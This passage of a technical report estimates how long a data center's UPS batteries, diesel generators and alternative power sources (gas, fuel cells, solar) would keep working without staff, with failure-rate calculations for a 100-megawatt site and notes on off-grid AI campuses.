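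Part of the reason is that most cells did not follow the square-root law closely. A more general formula replaces √*t* with *t* raised to a power *b*, and the fitted values of *b* had a standard deviation of 0.19. If *b* were 0.7 instead of 0.5 for the battery in the worked example, with the same 10.5% loss after 29 months, the battery would lose 28% in ten years instead of 21%, and 38% in 15 years instead of 26%. The two curves would be hard to tell apart in a short test.

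Laboratory tests can also overstate the capacity lost in storage, because measuring capacity means discharging and recharging the cell, which wears it slightly. *Physics-based modeling of cyclic and calendar aging of LIBs* (2026) compares cells measured every 6 weeks with cells measured once after 96 weeks, and finds that the measurements can cause more of the loss than the storage does. Those cells had some silicon in the negative electrode, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary graphite cells. An unattended UPS battery that rarely discharges could therefore age somewhat more slowly than the equation predicts.

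### Whether 10 to 15 years is realistic

UPS vendors commonly advertise a life of 10 to 15 years for lithium-ion batteries. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on how much capacity a battery can lose before the vendor considers it worn out. If the limit is 80% of the original capacity, the equation gives 8.7 years at 25 °C, or about 6 years if *b* is 0.7. If the limit is 70%, it gives almost 20 years, or about 11 with the higher *b*. Ten years is plausible for a good LFP battery in a cool room. Fifteen years requires either a limit below 80% or cells that age more slowly than the ones Naumann and colleagues tested. Lam and colleagues' LFP data cover only about half that time.

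An unattended site can accept a lower battery capacity than the vendor's limit. At 74% capacity, a five-minute battery would still last about 3.7 minutes, enough for a working generator to take over. The margin is smaller for rack batteries, which last only tens of seconds when new. For a central UPS with a battery in good condition, normal cell aging is very unlikely to be the limiting factor after one year and probably won't be after five.

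### Failures in the electronics

Marqusee and Stringer recommend planning for an MTTF of more than 10,000 hours for a complete lithium-ion storage system, which includes converters and controls as well as cells. The system is always on, so it reaches 10,000 running hours in less than 14 months. The next table applies the constant failure rate used earlier for generators.

| MTTF | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 5 years |
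|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 42% | 1% |
| 50,000 hours | 84% | 42% |
| 100,000 hours | 92% | 65% |

The first row is a lower bound, since the recommended MTTF is "more than" 10,000 hours. It also describes stationary storage in general rather than UPS units, whose failure rate may be quite different. But even an MTTF ten times as long would leave about a third of the units broken after five years without repairs. Marqusee and Stringer give an availability of 97%, which means a well-maintained system is out of service for about 11 days a year, but a unit that fails at an unattended site stays out of service.

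Several parts are likely to wear out before the cells:

- **Fans.** Their bearings wear and dust blocks the air filters. The electronics then overheat, and the UPS may shut down or switch to bypass, which leaves the servers without battery protection.
- **Converters.** Many contain electrolytic capacitors, which slowly dry out, and heat makes this faster. Staff normally replace fans and capacitors on a schedule.
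- **Contactors.** These are electrically operated switches that connect each string to the UPS. A worn contact or failed coil can disconnect a string of good cells.
- **The BMS itself.** A loose sensor wire can look like a dangerous cell voltage, and the BMS then opens the contactor.

The last fault becomes more likely as the number of cells increases. A string needs at least one voltage reading for each cell, or for each group of cells wired in parallel, so a string of 150 cells in series needs at least 150 readings. If one reading in a thousand failed each year and each failure disconnected the string, 14% of such strings would disconnect in the first year. No field data support that failure rate, but the example shows how reliable each sensor has to be.

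Fans and capacitors are also a problem in UPS units with lead-acid batteries. The main addition with lithium-ion is the battery management system (BMS), which gives a remote operator much better information about the cells than a VRLA battery usually provides. However, a false alarm from the BMS can disconnect the battery when nobody is on site to check the wiring.

### Lockout after a deep discharge

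The BMS has to disconnect the battery before any cell drains far enough to be damaged. For the Sony LFP cell that Schimpe and colleagues tested, the data sheet sets a minimum of 2.0 volts and a charging voltage of about 3.6 volts. It also permits charging only between 0 and 45 °C. A battery in an unheated room could therefore survive a winter outage but be unable to charge until the room warms up.

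When a long outage drains the battery to its normal cutoff, the BMS opens the contactor. The cells still hold some charge, but the BMS keeps draining them if it runs on their power. For example, if a 30-kilowatt-hour cabinet has 5% of its energy left and its electronics draw 10 watts, the remaining 1.5 kilowatt-hours last about six days. If the electronics switch off completely, the cells drain only through self-discharge, which normally takes months.

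If a cell discharges below its safe minimum voltage, copper can dissolve from the foil that carries current to the graphite. When the cell charges again, the dissolved copper can form metal deposits that short-circuit the cell. The battery management system (BMS) may therefore prevent a deeply discharged battery from recharging, even after grid power returns.

The system's design and how far the voltage fell determine who can clear the lockout. After a normal cutoff, many systems reconnect automatically once the charger has power. After a more serious fault, the battery usually stays locked out until a technician measures the cells and resets the BMS, often with the manufacturer's software. An operator can clear the lockout remotely only if the manufacturer allows it and the BMS has power. Overriding the lockout without inspecting the cells risks a fire.

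As with lead-acid batteries, the safest approach is to shut down the servers and isolate the battery before it is empty. About half charge is a good level for lithium-ion cells because they age slowly there and have plenty of charge left to lose to self-discharge. The operator also has to make sure that the BMS stops drawing power from the cells and that somebody can reconnect the battery remotely.

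### Fire

A lithium-ion cell can overheat because of an internal short circuit, overcharging or damage. Above a certain temperature, its own chemical reactions produce heat faster than the cell can shed it. The cell then vents flammable gas and can trigger the same reactions in neighboring cells. LFP cells are harder to push into this state than NMC cells and release less heat, but their gas can also burn or explode.

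On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion UPS battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that runs South Korean government systems. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement to separate them from the servers. The fire lasted about 22 hours, destroyed 384 battery packs and took more than 600 government systems offline. The batteries were about 11 years old, a year past their ten-year warranty. But the fire started while workers were handling the batteries, so it is poor evidence that an old battery will catch fire if left alone.

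An unattended site avoids accidents of that kind, but nobody can fight a fire there. Automatic gas systems can put out flames without cooling the cells enough to stop the reaction, so the fire may start again. A remote operator who notices a cell warming early can stop charging and disconnect its string, but this will not stop the reaction once it has started. The damage then depends mostly on the building's layout. A fire in a separate battery room may disable only one group of UPS units, while a fire next to the servers could end operations even if the fuel tanks are full.

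### Batteries that smooth AI workloads

Some batteries at AI data centers work much harder than standby batteries. When a company trains a large model, thousands of processors start and pause together, so the site's power demand can swing by a large fraction within seconds. Operators install batteries to absorb these swings, which can also damage on-site engines and turbines. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report from August 2026, says such batteries have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Its sources, the Uptime Institute and other people who work with operators, give no figures for how often this happens.

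This wear comes from heavy cycling, so it does not contradict the evidence that cells can last for years on standby. As a rough calculation, suppose a battery can supply its full power for 15 minutes and spends half of each day discharging at that power and half recharging, alternating every few seconds. Twelve hours of discharge a day equals 48 full discharges. Schimpe and colleagues cite LFP cells that lasted more than 5,000 full cycles before falling below 80%. At 48 cycles a day, the battery would reach 5,000 in about 104 days, and a five-minute battery would reach it in about 35.

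Real swings are usually smaller than the battery's full power, and many shallow cycles may do less damage than full cycles that deliver the same total energy. But rapid cycling heats the cells, which ages them faster. The estimate is therefore only good enough to show that "months or even weeks" is physically plausible.

If the same battery smooths the load and backs up the servers, it may already be badly worn when the staff leave, and the calendar-aging equation will greatly overestimate its remaining life. A remote operator can stop most of the cycling by pausing training or running a steadier workload, but cannot undo the existing wear.

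## A worked estimate for a 100-megawatt site

Forty-eight hours of fuel is far more than a site needs for the average grid outage, but not enough if the grid stays down permanently. This estimate is for a site that draws 100 megawatts and has 48 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, two fewer than in the earlier example. It needs 40 of them at full load. The generators share a bulk tank holding 1.3 million liters, and the switchgear can connect any generator to any part of the load.

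### How often the grid fails, and for how long

The average US customer lost power 1.52 times in 2024, for an average of 6.7 hours each time, according to utility data in the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*. Hurricanes made that year unusually bad. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) attributes 80% of the lost hours to major events, and its figures for the previous decade come to a total of about six hours without power a year.

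European grids are more reliable. *Security of EU electricity supply* (2025), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, reports an average of 1 hour 45 minutes of interruptions a year for 2021–2024, including planned ones. None of the outages was caused by too little generation. Swissinfo's *21 minutes of power interruption per end customer in 2024* reports 0.34 interruptions per customer in Switzerland, or about one every three years. By contrast, Puerto Rico's grid failed about 17 times in 2025, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026).

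| Place and year | Interruptions per customer | Average length | Total for the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2024 | 0.34 | 1 hour | 21 minutes | Swissinfo |
| United States, 2024, without major events | 1.04 | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | EIA |
| Virginia, 2024 | 1.63 | 4.3 hours | 7 hours | EIA |
| United States, 2024 | 1.52 | 6.7 hours | 10.2 hours | EIA |
| South Carolina, 2024 | 2.37 | 22 hours | 52 hours | EIA |
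| Puerto Rico, 2025 | About 17 | 3.5 hours | 59 hours | EIA |

Even in South Carolina, the average interruption was less than half as long as the fuel would last. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, lasted about 10 hours, according to ACER. But some outages last much longer than the average, and some customers in South Carolina must have waited several days. These figures also cover all customers, mostly homes on local lines that storms damage easily. A data center with two high-voltage feeds probably loses power less often.

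Ordinary outages still matter because they use up stored fuel. The estimate assumes two hours of outages a year, plus short monthly tests that together burn about one more hour's worth of fuel a year. The 48-hour supply then shrinks to 45 hours after one year and 33 after five. With six hours of outages a year, the US average for the decade before 2024, only 13 hours' worth would be left after five years. If every year were like 2024, the tank would be empty before the end of the fifth year.

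### How long a grid runs without its operators

The grid could also fail permanently because the people who run it are gone. No regulator or grid operator appears to have published an estimate of how long that would take, so there is only informal opinion, much of it in answer to questions about zombies. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the research on the human side of grid resilience as very poor.

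The most detailed estimate comes from Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column on the Straight Dope website. Una has spent many months in power-plant control rooms and also asked nuclear operators and pipeline experts. If the staff disappeared within a few hours, the column expects different kinds of plant to last for different times:

| Plant | Time without staff | Main reason it stops |
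|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | An alarm needs a response every 1–3 hours, and bulldozers must keep supplying coal |
| Gas | Usually 1–3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault or a required operator response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because each plant that stops puts more strain on the rest. Una guesses that blackouts would begin within 4–6 hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours. After a week, few sites would still have power. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours and bring down the grid.

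Neither source is strong evidence. Una wrote when coal supplied about half of US electricity, much more than it does now. National Geographic also gives a 40% failure rate for backup generators without citing a source.

A grid that collapsed this way would not come back by itself. Restarting it from a complete shutdown, known as a black start, requires power plants, substations and control rooms to communicate. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021) explains that the communication networks also need electricity, and that their backup generators gradually break down or run out of fuel.

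With some warning, operators could keep parts of the grid running longer. Una suggests splitting it into islands and cutting off areas that no longer need power. Coal plants have about 45–60 days of fuel on hand, and nuclear plants might run for a year or more before refueling. Diesel deliveries could stop well before then, because refineries would have to shut down after losing 30% of their staff, according to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015).

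If grid operators and data-center staff all disappear suddenly, the long outage therefore begins within about a day to a week. Even if Una's guess is ten times too short, the backup equipment will have gone without maintenance for only a few weeks or months by then, so the day-one case is the closest match. The one-year and five-year cases apply mainly when a data center loses its own staff while other people keep the grid running.

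### The inputs

In the table, "measured" figures come from field records of similar equipment, "extrapolated" figures are calculated from such records, and "assumed" figures are judgments.

| Input | Day one | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator not out of service | 99.5%, measured | 99.5%, assumed | 99.5%, assumed |
| Generator fails to start | 0.94%, measured | 15%, extrapolated | 70%, assumed |
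| Generator's mean time to failure (MTTF) | 1,100 hours, measured | 500 hours, assumed | 61 hours, assumed |
| Fuel left, in hours at full load | 48, assumed | 45, extrapolated | 33, extrapolated |
| Condition of the fuel | Good, assumed | Good, assumed | Good, assumed |
| UPS unit in service when the staff leave | 97%, assumed | 97%, assumed | 97%, assumed |
| MTTF of the UPS electronics | 50,000 hours, assumed | 50,000 hours, assumed | 50,000 hours, assumed |
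| Lead-acid blocks that fail open | 1% a year, extrapolated | 1% a year, extrapolated | 1% a year, extrapolated |

The five-year estimate uses 70% for failed starts because the earlier formula, which gives 43–63%, leaves out the aging of starter batteries. Its 61-hour figure comes from the neglected generators in Hong Kong, and applying it to engines that nobody has touched for five years is an assumption.

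The figure for UPS electronics is also uncertain. Marqusee and Stringer found that one supplier of lithium-ion storage systems quoted 58,400 hours, while engineering models gave 3,400 to 28,000. They recommend 10,000 to 20,000. The estimate uses 50,000 because a UPS on standby is used less heavily than most grid storage, but that figure may be too high.

### If the outage begins on day one

With either type of battery, about 97% of the UPS units power their servers until the generators take over. Each generator has a 0.995 × 0.9906 = 98.6% chance of starting, so about 47 of the 48 start.

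The chance that a given generator is still running after 48 hours is:

0.986 × e^(−48/1,100) = 94%

When the fuel runs out, about 45 engines are left, five more than the site needs. The chance that fewer than 40 are left is about 0.13%, or one in 770.

Good maintenance before the staff leave makes a large difference. With the Hong Kong failure rates, the same calculation gives:

0.995 × 0.9835 × e^(−48/61) = 45%

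Only about 21 engines would still be running, enough for 53 megawatts. The site would drop below 40 engines after about ten hours.

### If it begins after one year

The chance that a UPS unit still works is 0.97 × e^(−8,760/50,000) = 81%. This figure applies to lithium-ion units, because their cells should still have plenty of capacity. Lead-acid units also need a working string of batteries. If each unit has two strings and either can carry the load until the generators start, the chance is 0.81 × (1 − 0.33²) = 72%.

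Each generator has a 0.995 × 0.85 = 85% chance of starting, so about 41 start, just enough for full load. The chance that at least 40 start is 68%. After 45 hours, each generator's chance of still running is 0.85 × e^(−45/500) = 77%, so 37 generators remain, supplying 93 megawatts. The fuel lasts about 46 hours rather than 45 because the site runs slightly below full load.

A shortage of 7 megawatts is harmless if a remote operator or the controls switch off some servers in time. If they don't, the remaining engines overload, and their protective systems may shut them down one after another.

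Failed UPS units reduce this risk because the servers that lose power at the start of the outage draw nothing until somebody restarts them. With lithium-ion batteries, the initial load is therefore only about 81 megawatts, and the losses from batteries and engines overlap. About 81% of the servers could run without interruption until the fuel runs out, or 72% with lead-acid batteries. An operator could restart some of the others if their UPS units let generator power through.

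### If it begins after five years

Only 40% of the lithium-ion UPS units still work (0.97 × e^(−43,800/50,000)). For lead-acid units, the estimate is 10% (0.40 × (1 − 0.87²)), which is optimistic for batteries that old.

About 14 engines start (48 × 0.995 × 0.3), enough for 36 megawatts. Half of them fail within about 42 hours. If the operator keeps reducing the load to match the engines still running, the last one typically stops after about eight days with roughly a third of the fuel left, so engine failures now limit the runtime instead of fuel.

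| Result | Day one | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS units that bridge, lithium-ion | 97% | 81% | 40% |
| UPS units that bridge, lead-acid | 97% | 72% | 10% |
| Engines that start | 47 | 41 | 14 |
| Chance that at least 40 start | Over 99.9% | 68% | Practically zero |
| Engines running after 45 hours | 45 | 37 | 7 |
| Power available after 45 hours | 100 MW | 93 MW | 17 MW |
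| Chance of full power after 45 hours | 99.9% | 21% | Practically zero |
| What ends the run | Fuel, after 48 hours | Fuel, after about 46 hours | Engines, after about 8 days |

### With the load cut to 1 megawatt

Now suppose the operator cuts the load to 1 megawatt as soon as the long outage begins and runs one engine at a time. An engine at 40% of its rating burns about 310 liters an hour, so a full tank lasts 1,296,000 ÷ 310 = 4,180 hours, or 174 days.

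The engines can supply far more hours than that on day one. If 47 engines start and their mean time to failure is 1,100 hours, they supply about 52,000 hours in total. The total is still about 20,000 after one year, but only about 870 after five.

| Limit | Day one | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 174 days | 163 days | 120 days |
| Engines | Almost 6 years | 2.3 years | 36 days |
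| Shorter of the two | 174 days | 163 days | 36 days |

The long engine run times leave out servicing. This is not a problem if all 48 engines take turns, but if only eight of them can supply the data hall in use, each has to run for more than 520 hours, slightly past the usual service interval. The engines would also need automatic oil top-up.

Fuel age matters more here than at full load. In the one-year case, the last of the diesel is at least 17 months old when an engine burns it. That is past the planning life of ordinary road diesel, so the generators could stop months before the tank is empty. FAME-free diesel is more likely to stay usable for the whole run.

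Batteries are less of a problem because a 1-megawatt load needs only a small part of the UPS system. If the site has 100 UPS units of 1 megawatt each, about 40 would still work after five years if they use lithium-ion batteries, or about 10 if they use lead-acid, and the operator could choose to run servers connected to one of them. That unit's battery would have to power the servers each time the running engine fails, until the next engine starts. This would happen about four times in the day-one case and eight times in the one-year case.

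Running two engines at once would avoid most of these interruptions, but it would use about a quarter more fuel. Each engine would also run at only 20% of its rating, which risks wet stacking.

### Which inputs matter most

Failed starts, MTTF and the fuel used before the long outage affect run time most. The next table shows the effect of changing each one separately. Where two values appear, the first is for the one-year case and the second is for the five-year case.

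| Change | Power after 45 hours, one-year case | Run time at 1 MW, one-year case | Power after 45 hours, five-year case | Run time at 1 MW, five-year case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 MW | 163 days | 17 MW | 36 days |
| Fewer failed starts (10%; 43%) | 98 MW | 163 days | 33 MW | 69 days |
| More failed starts (20%; 90%) | 87 MW | 163 days | 6 MW | 12 days |
| Longer MTTF (1,100 hours; 500 hours) | 97 MW | 163 days | 33 MW | 120 days |
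| Shorter MTTF (61 hours; 20 hours) | 49 MW | 103 days | 4 MW | 12 days |
| More fuel used beforehand (11 hours a year) | None, fuel ends after about 38 hours | 134 days | None | None |

The one-year results are fairly stable unless the engines deteriorate as badly as the Hong Kong fleet did. The five-year results at 1 megawatt range from zero to 120 days, so 36 days is only a rough middle value.

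The day-one estimate is the most reliable. Marqusee and Stringer put the mean time to failure of well-maintained generators at 800 to 2,400 hours. Even at 800 hours, the chance that at least 40 engines still work after 48 hours is over 99%.

The UPS results depend heavily on the assumed MTTF of the electronics. At 15,000 hours, the middle of the range that Marqusee and Stringer recommend for storage systems, only 54% of lithium-ion units would still work after one year and 5% after five. More servers would then go down at the start of the outage, but the generators would run for just as long.

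### Faults that stop many engines at once

All of these figures assume that engines fail independently, but one bad fuel delivery could affect every engine that draws on the shared tank. At the card-processing center described earlier, microbial slime blocked the filters after four hours. If the same happened to every engine here, the full-load run would last four hours instead of 48. At 1 megawatt, 47 engines running in turn for four hours each would last about eight days instead of 174.

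Such a delivery can dominate the risk even if it is unlikely. A 2% chance of one, which is purely an assumption, would raise the chance of losing full power within 48 hours on day one from 0.13% to 2.1%, about 16 times as high.

Separate tanks limit the damage from a bad fuel delivery, but when an engine fails, the fuel in its tank is wasted. At 1 megawatt, separate tanks would shorten the average run from 174 days to 165 on day one, from 163 to 127 after one year and from 36 to 23 after five years. But if a bad delivery reached only half of the tanks, the day-one run would still last about 86 days, compared with eight days for a shared tank.

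A fault in the controls can be worse. If none of the engines receives a start signal, as in London, the site loses power when its batteries run out after a few minutes, unless a remote operator can start the engines another way.

Starter batteries are the main shared risk after five years. An average of 14 working engines could be realistic if the site replaced its batteries at different times and some are still good. If technicians installed all the batteries at the same time, the site might instead have nearly all its engines working or none.

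## Designs that last longer without people

An owner who expected to lose a site's staff could improve many of the numbers in that estimate beforehand. Some changes are simple, such as ordering a different fuel. Generating electricity on site all the time, from pipeline gas or sunlight, is more expensive, but the site would no longer depend on stored diesel.

### Larger tanks and better fuel

At full load, the fuel normally runs out before the engines fail, so the obvious change is a larger tank. The table applies the day-one failure rates to larger fuel stores at the same 100-megawatt site with 48 generators.

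| Fuel stored | Volume | Engines left when it runs out | Chance of full power until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.3 million liters | 45 | 99.9% |
| 4 days | 2.6 million liters | 43 | 96% |
| 1 week | 4.5 million liters | 41 | 68% |
| 2 weeks | 9.1 million liters | 35 | 6% |

After about eight days, on average, fewer than the 40 engines needed are still running, so storing more than a week's diesel makes sense only if the operator can cut the load.

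At 1 megawatt, doubling the fuel store from two days to four extends a run that starts on day one from 174 days to 348. It adds nothing to the expected 36 days for a run that starts after five years, because the engines fail before the fuel runs out. The extra fuel does help if earlier use is heavy. If outages and tests burn 11 hours' worth of fuel a year, the smaller store is empty by the end of the fifth year, while the larger one has 41 hours left.

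Fuel in a larger store also has to keep for longer. With four days' fuel in the one-year case, the 1-megawatt run would last 337 days, and the last of the fuel would be 23 months old. Low-sulfur heating oil without FAME should still be usable at that age, but ordinary road diesel might not be. The choice of fuel makes little difference for a two-day run that starts on day one.

The benefit of automatic polishing is harder to estimate. The pump would have to move about 7,700 liters an hour to treat 1.3 million liters in a week. The earlier condensation estimate scales up to 30 to 150 kilograms of water a year, so a self-draining separator with a 1,000-liter waste tank could handle five years of water. The filters are a bigger problem, because fuel at the Savannah River limit of 20 milligrams of solids per liter would leave about 26 kilograms on them. The system would therefore need very large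 filters, or spare ones that it could switch to automatically.

Polishing also leaves the acids in the fuel and does not replace used-up antioxidant. A reasonable guess is that it would add a year of storage life if the tank starts clean, but probably much less if microbes are already on the tank walls.

### Engines that start and keep running

Without automatic oil top-up, an engine may shut down before it uses even a two-day fuel supply. At 2 megawatts, a generator burns about 1.6 to 4.3 liters of oil an hour. If it had, for illustration, 50 liters between its full and minimum marks, it would shut down after 12 to 31 hours. A 1,000-liter supply of top-up oil would last 10 to 26 days, but the usual 500-hour oil change would be due after about three weeks.

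Engines built for continuous duty should also fail less often, but Marqusee and Stringer give no figures for such diesels. The nearest comparison is large gas engines that generate power routinely, which have an MTTF of 2,300 hours, compared with 1,100. If continuous-duty diesels matched that, the chance of full power for two weeks, with enough fuel, would rise from 6% to 72%. But part of the advantage may come from regular use. The gas engines ran 40–50% of the time, so staff had many chances to notice problems such as a weak hose. An engine of the same design that sat idle for years might be less reliable.

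In the five-year case, the best investment is probably a more reliable starting system. Nuclear-plant generators, most of which start on compressed air, have a 0.3% failure rate. At that rate, the earlier monthly formula gives a 17% chance that an engine won't start after five years. About 40 engines would start instead of 14, and the 1-megawatt run would last about 100 days instead of 36. This is a best case, because nuclear plants also maintain their generators unusually well, and an air tank loses pressure if its compressor breaks.

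### Cooler battery rooms

Cooling a battery room from 25 to 20 °C adds two to two and a half years to the life of a lead-acid battery that would otherwise last five. The standard aging equation predicts that a fully charged lithium iron phosphate battery will take 11 years to fall to 80% capacity at 20 °C, compared with 8.7 years at 25 °C.

The effect on the whole UPS is smaller, because the electronics often fail first. If the failure rate of lead-acid blocks falls in proportion to their longer life, the share of lead-acid UPS units still working after one year rises from 72% to 76%. The lithium-ion share stays at 81% unless the cooler air also protects the fans and capacitors, which it probably does to some extent. A naturally cool room, such as one below ground, also stays cool if the air conditioning breaks down.

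### Engines and turbines on a gas pipeline

Even with these changes, a diesel site has only the fuel in its tanks. "Behind-the-meter" generation, in which the generators are on the site's side of the utility's electricity meter, can avoid that limit. Sites that use it may be connected to the grid or off-grid.

The next table uses the failure data that Marqusee and Stringer recommend. It shows the chance that a single unit, or a solar installation with one central inverter, is available at the start and then runs without failing. An inverter converts direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current.

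| Source of power | MTTF | Still running after 2 weeks | Still running after 90 days | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby diesel generator | 1,100 hours | 73% | 14% | Fuel deliveries, oil, filters |
| Gas engine above 800 kW | 2,300 hours | 85% | 38% | Pipeline pressure, frequent servicing |
| Gas turbine above 5 MW | 3,250 hours | 87% | 50% | Pipeline pressure, longer but rarer servicing |
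| Solar with one central inverter | 13,500 hours | 96% | 84% | Sunlight, inverter repairs |
| Lithium-ion storage | Over 10,000 hours | 94% | 78% | A source to charge it, replacement units |

The 90-day figures are optimistic, because the data come from machines that people serviced. Large gas engines had maintenance about every 26 days, for seven hours on average, and large turbines about every five and a half months, for about four days. The records are also from 2000–2002 and cover only a combined 36 years of operation for the engines and 90 for the turbines. Smaller gas machines do no better than diesels. Engines below 800 kilowatts have a mean time to failure of 920 hours.

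New AI sites use very large fleets of engines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that was about to open in September 2026. It has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each for 1.4 gigawatts of servers. With a mean time to failure of 2,300 hours, 500 running engines would have about five failures a day. Without repairs, the fleet could no longer power even the servers after about 38 days, and it would fall short sooner because it must also power the cooling.

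Such engines can go years between overhauls, but they still need people in the meantime. Caterpillar gives the example of a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of near-constant running, and a major one after 80,000 hours, or ten years. Holbrook and colleagues say that a permanently off-grid site also needs daily operating staff, scheduled maintenance and spare parts.

It also needs gas at sufficient pressure. A contract for "firm" supply guarantees a maximum daily quantity and sometimes a minimum pressure. The pipeline company can cut off "interruptible" customers when gas is short. A site may need its own compressors, and a change in gas composition can force the engines to run at lower power.

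The value of a pipeline therefore depends on which people are missing. If only the data center's staff are gone, gas can keep arriving, and power can last for weeks or months until the machines fail. If the people who run the gas network are gone too, the pipeline may not outlast a diesel tank. By Una's estimate, gas plants would lose pressure within one to three days, about as long as many sites' diesel lasts at full load. A site can make its diesel last much longer by reducing its load, but using less gas at one site would not keep up the pressure in the network.

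### Fuel cells

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Unlike engines, they have no pistons or spinning shafts, but the ones data centers buy usually run on pipeline gas, so they stop when the pipeline loses pressure. Their cell stacks also lose output with use and need replacing every few years.

Marqusee and Stringer leave fuel cells out of their estimates, so fuel cells can't be compared fairly with engines. Fuel cells are no longer experimental, though. POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026) reports that the data-center company Equinix has installed more than 100 megawatts of Bloom's fuel cells over a decade. Bloom does most of the installation and maintenance, which suggests that an owner without Bloom's technicians could have trouble keeping the cells running.

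Fuel cells also need another device to handle sudden changes in load. Bloom uses supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45-gigawatt Oracle campus in New Mexico, would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation is 58 megawatts.

Short circuits can also be harder to disconnect on a site without engines or a grid connection. Engines and turbines can push five to ten times their rated current into a fault, which trips the nearest breaker. Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries supply power through electronics that limit the current to about 1.2 to 2 times the rated level, so ordinary breakers may not trip.

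### Solar panels with large batteries

Solar power needs no fuel deliveries or pipeline, so it comes closest to a supply that could continue without people. The panels have a failure rate of only 0.035 per million hours, but a central inverter fails about 2,000 times as often. Inverters accounted for 94% of reported hardware faults in recent utility-scale systems, and repairs to a solar installation took from days to months.

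Marqusee and Stringer give a mean time to failure of 300,000 hours for solar installations with several inverters. This figure is for a complete loss of power within two weeks, so it cannot be used to estimate the gradual loss of output over years. If each inverter fails at a rate of once per 13,500 hours and none are repaired, about half would still work after one year and only 4% after five. Published failure rates vary so widely that the five-year share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 60%.

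The AI company Crusoe runs a data center with solar panels and batteries in Sparks, Nevada, with staff nearby, on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* describes it at its launch as a 1-megawatt demonstration with 20 acres of solar panels. Its used electric-car batteries store 63 megawatt-hours and can deliver up to 12 megawatts. Fully charged, they could carry a 1-megawatt load for about two and a half days without sun.

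According to Crusoe (2026), the system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which leaves about 41 hours without power. With the grid as backup, Crusoe's cloud service reached 99.9%. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* notes that 99.2% is low for a data center and that Redwood did not explain the figure further. However, 99.2% is a good result for a load that can pause and restart.

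Crusoe now plans to expand from four server modules to 24, which would need 20 megawatts, on what Redwood calls the same energy infrastructure. Even if solar panels covered all 20 acres, they would average only about 4 megawatts over the year, and the 63 megawatt-hours of storage would last about three hours at 20 megawatts. The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the larger site would perform without the grid.

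If an unattended site kept the original proportions, its solar array and battery would each start with four times the capacity that a 1-megawatt load needs, divided among many independent units. At the failure rates above, the inverters would fall to a quarter of their original number after 2.1 years. With an MTTF of 10,000 to 20,000 hours, the batteries would reach the same point after 1.6 to 3.2 years. The site might run for about one and a half to two years, compared with 174 days for the diesel site on day one.

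That estimate extrapolates far beyond two weeks of data. It also leaves out short winter days, dust on the panels and any fault in the shared controls. But unlike a site that runs on diesel generators, a solar site that loses power can come back the next morning if its controls can restart by themselves.

### What has gone wrong at off-grid AI sites

The failure rates above come mostly from machines with ordinary loads, not the rapidly changing loads of AI training. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can twist the shaft between a turbine and its generator and shorten its life. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries in response.

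Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the power and data-center industries, and several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines. One said that turbines at Colossus had cracked. The head of a hydrogen company reported cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK. None of these people said how many machines failed, so their accounts cannot replace the MTTF figures, but they suggest that 2,300 or 3,250 hours may be too optimistic for a site that trains models. As with batteries, a steadier workload would reduce the strain on engines and turbines.

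Staffed sites have also had long interruptions. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* describes a Virginia data center whose gas turbines went offline for 24 hours in July 2026, leaving it on diesel generators. The site was probably Vantage VA2 in Sterling, which Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* calls the first data center in Virginia to run entirely off the grid. VA2 has eight turbines totaling 132 megawatts. If all eight stopped together, a shared fault is much more likely than eight separate ones.

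VA2 also has a permit for 51 diesel generators, including two for restarting the turbines. Without them, the turbine failure would have shut the site down for a day.

Axios also mentions reports that an AI campus in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. A person who finances such projects told Malik that some sites were up only about 80% of the time, or offline about 73 days a year. That is one anonymous estimate, and it may include outages with causes other than power.

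Developers expect off-grid sites to be less reliable than grid-connected ones. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime, which allows about 88 or 9 hours of downtime a year, respectively. These targets depend on staff repairing whatever breaks.

### How common these sites are

Few data centers run this way yet. Holbrook and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the industry, expect behind-the-meter plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US server capacity by the end of 2026. Virginia alone has permitted 27 gigawatts of diesel generators. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures server capacity and the second measures generator capacity, but the gap is very large. A US government survey program cited by Marqusee and Stringer found that diesel provided 85% of backup power at critical infrastructure of all kinds.

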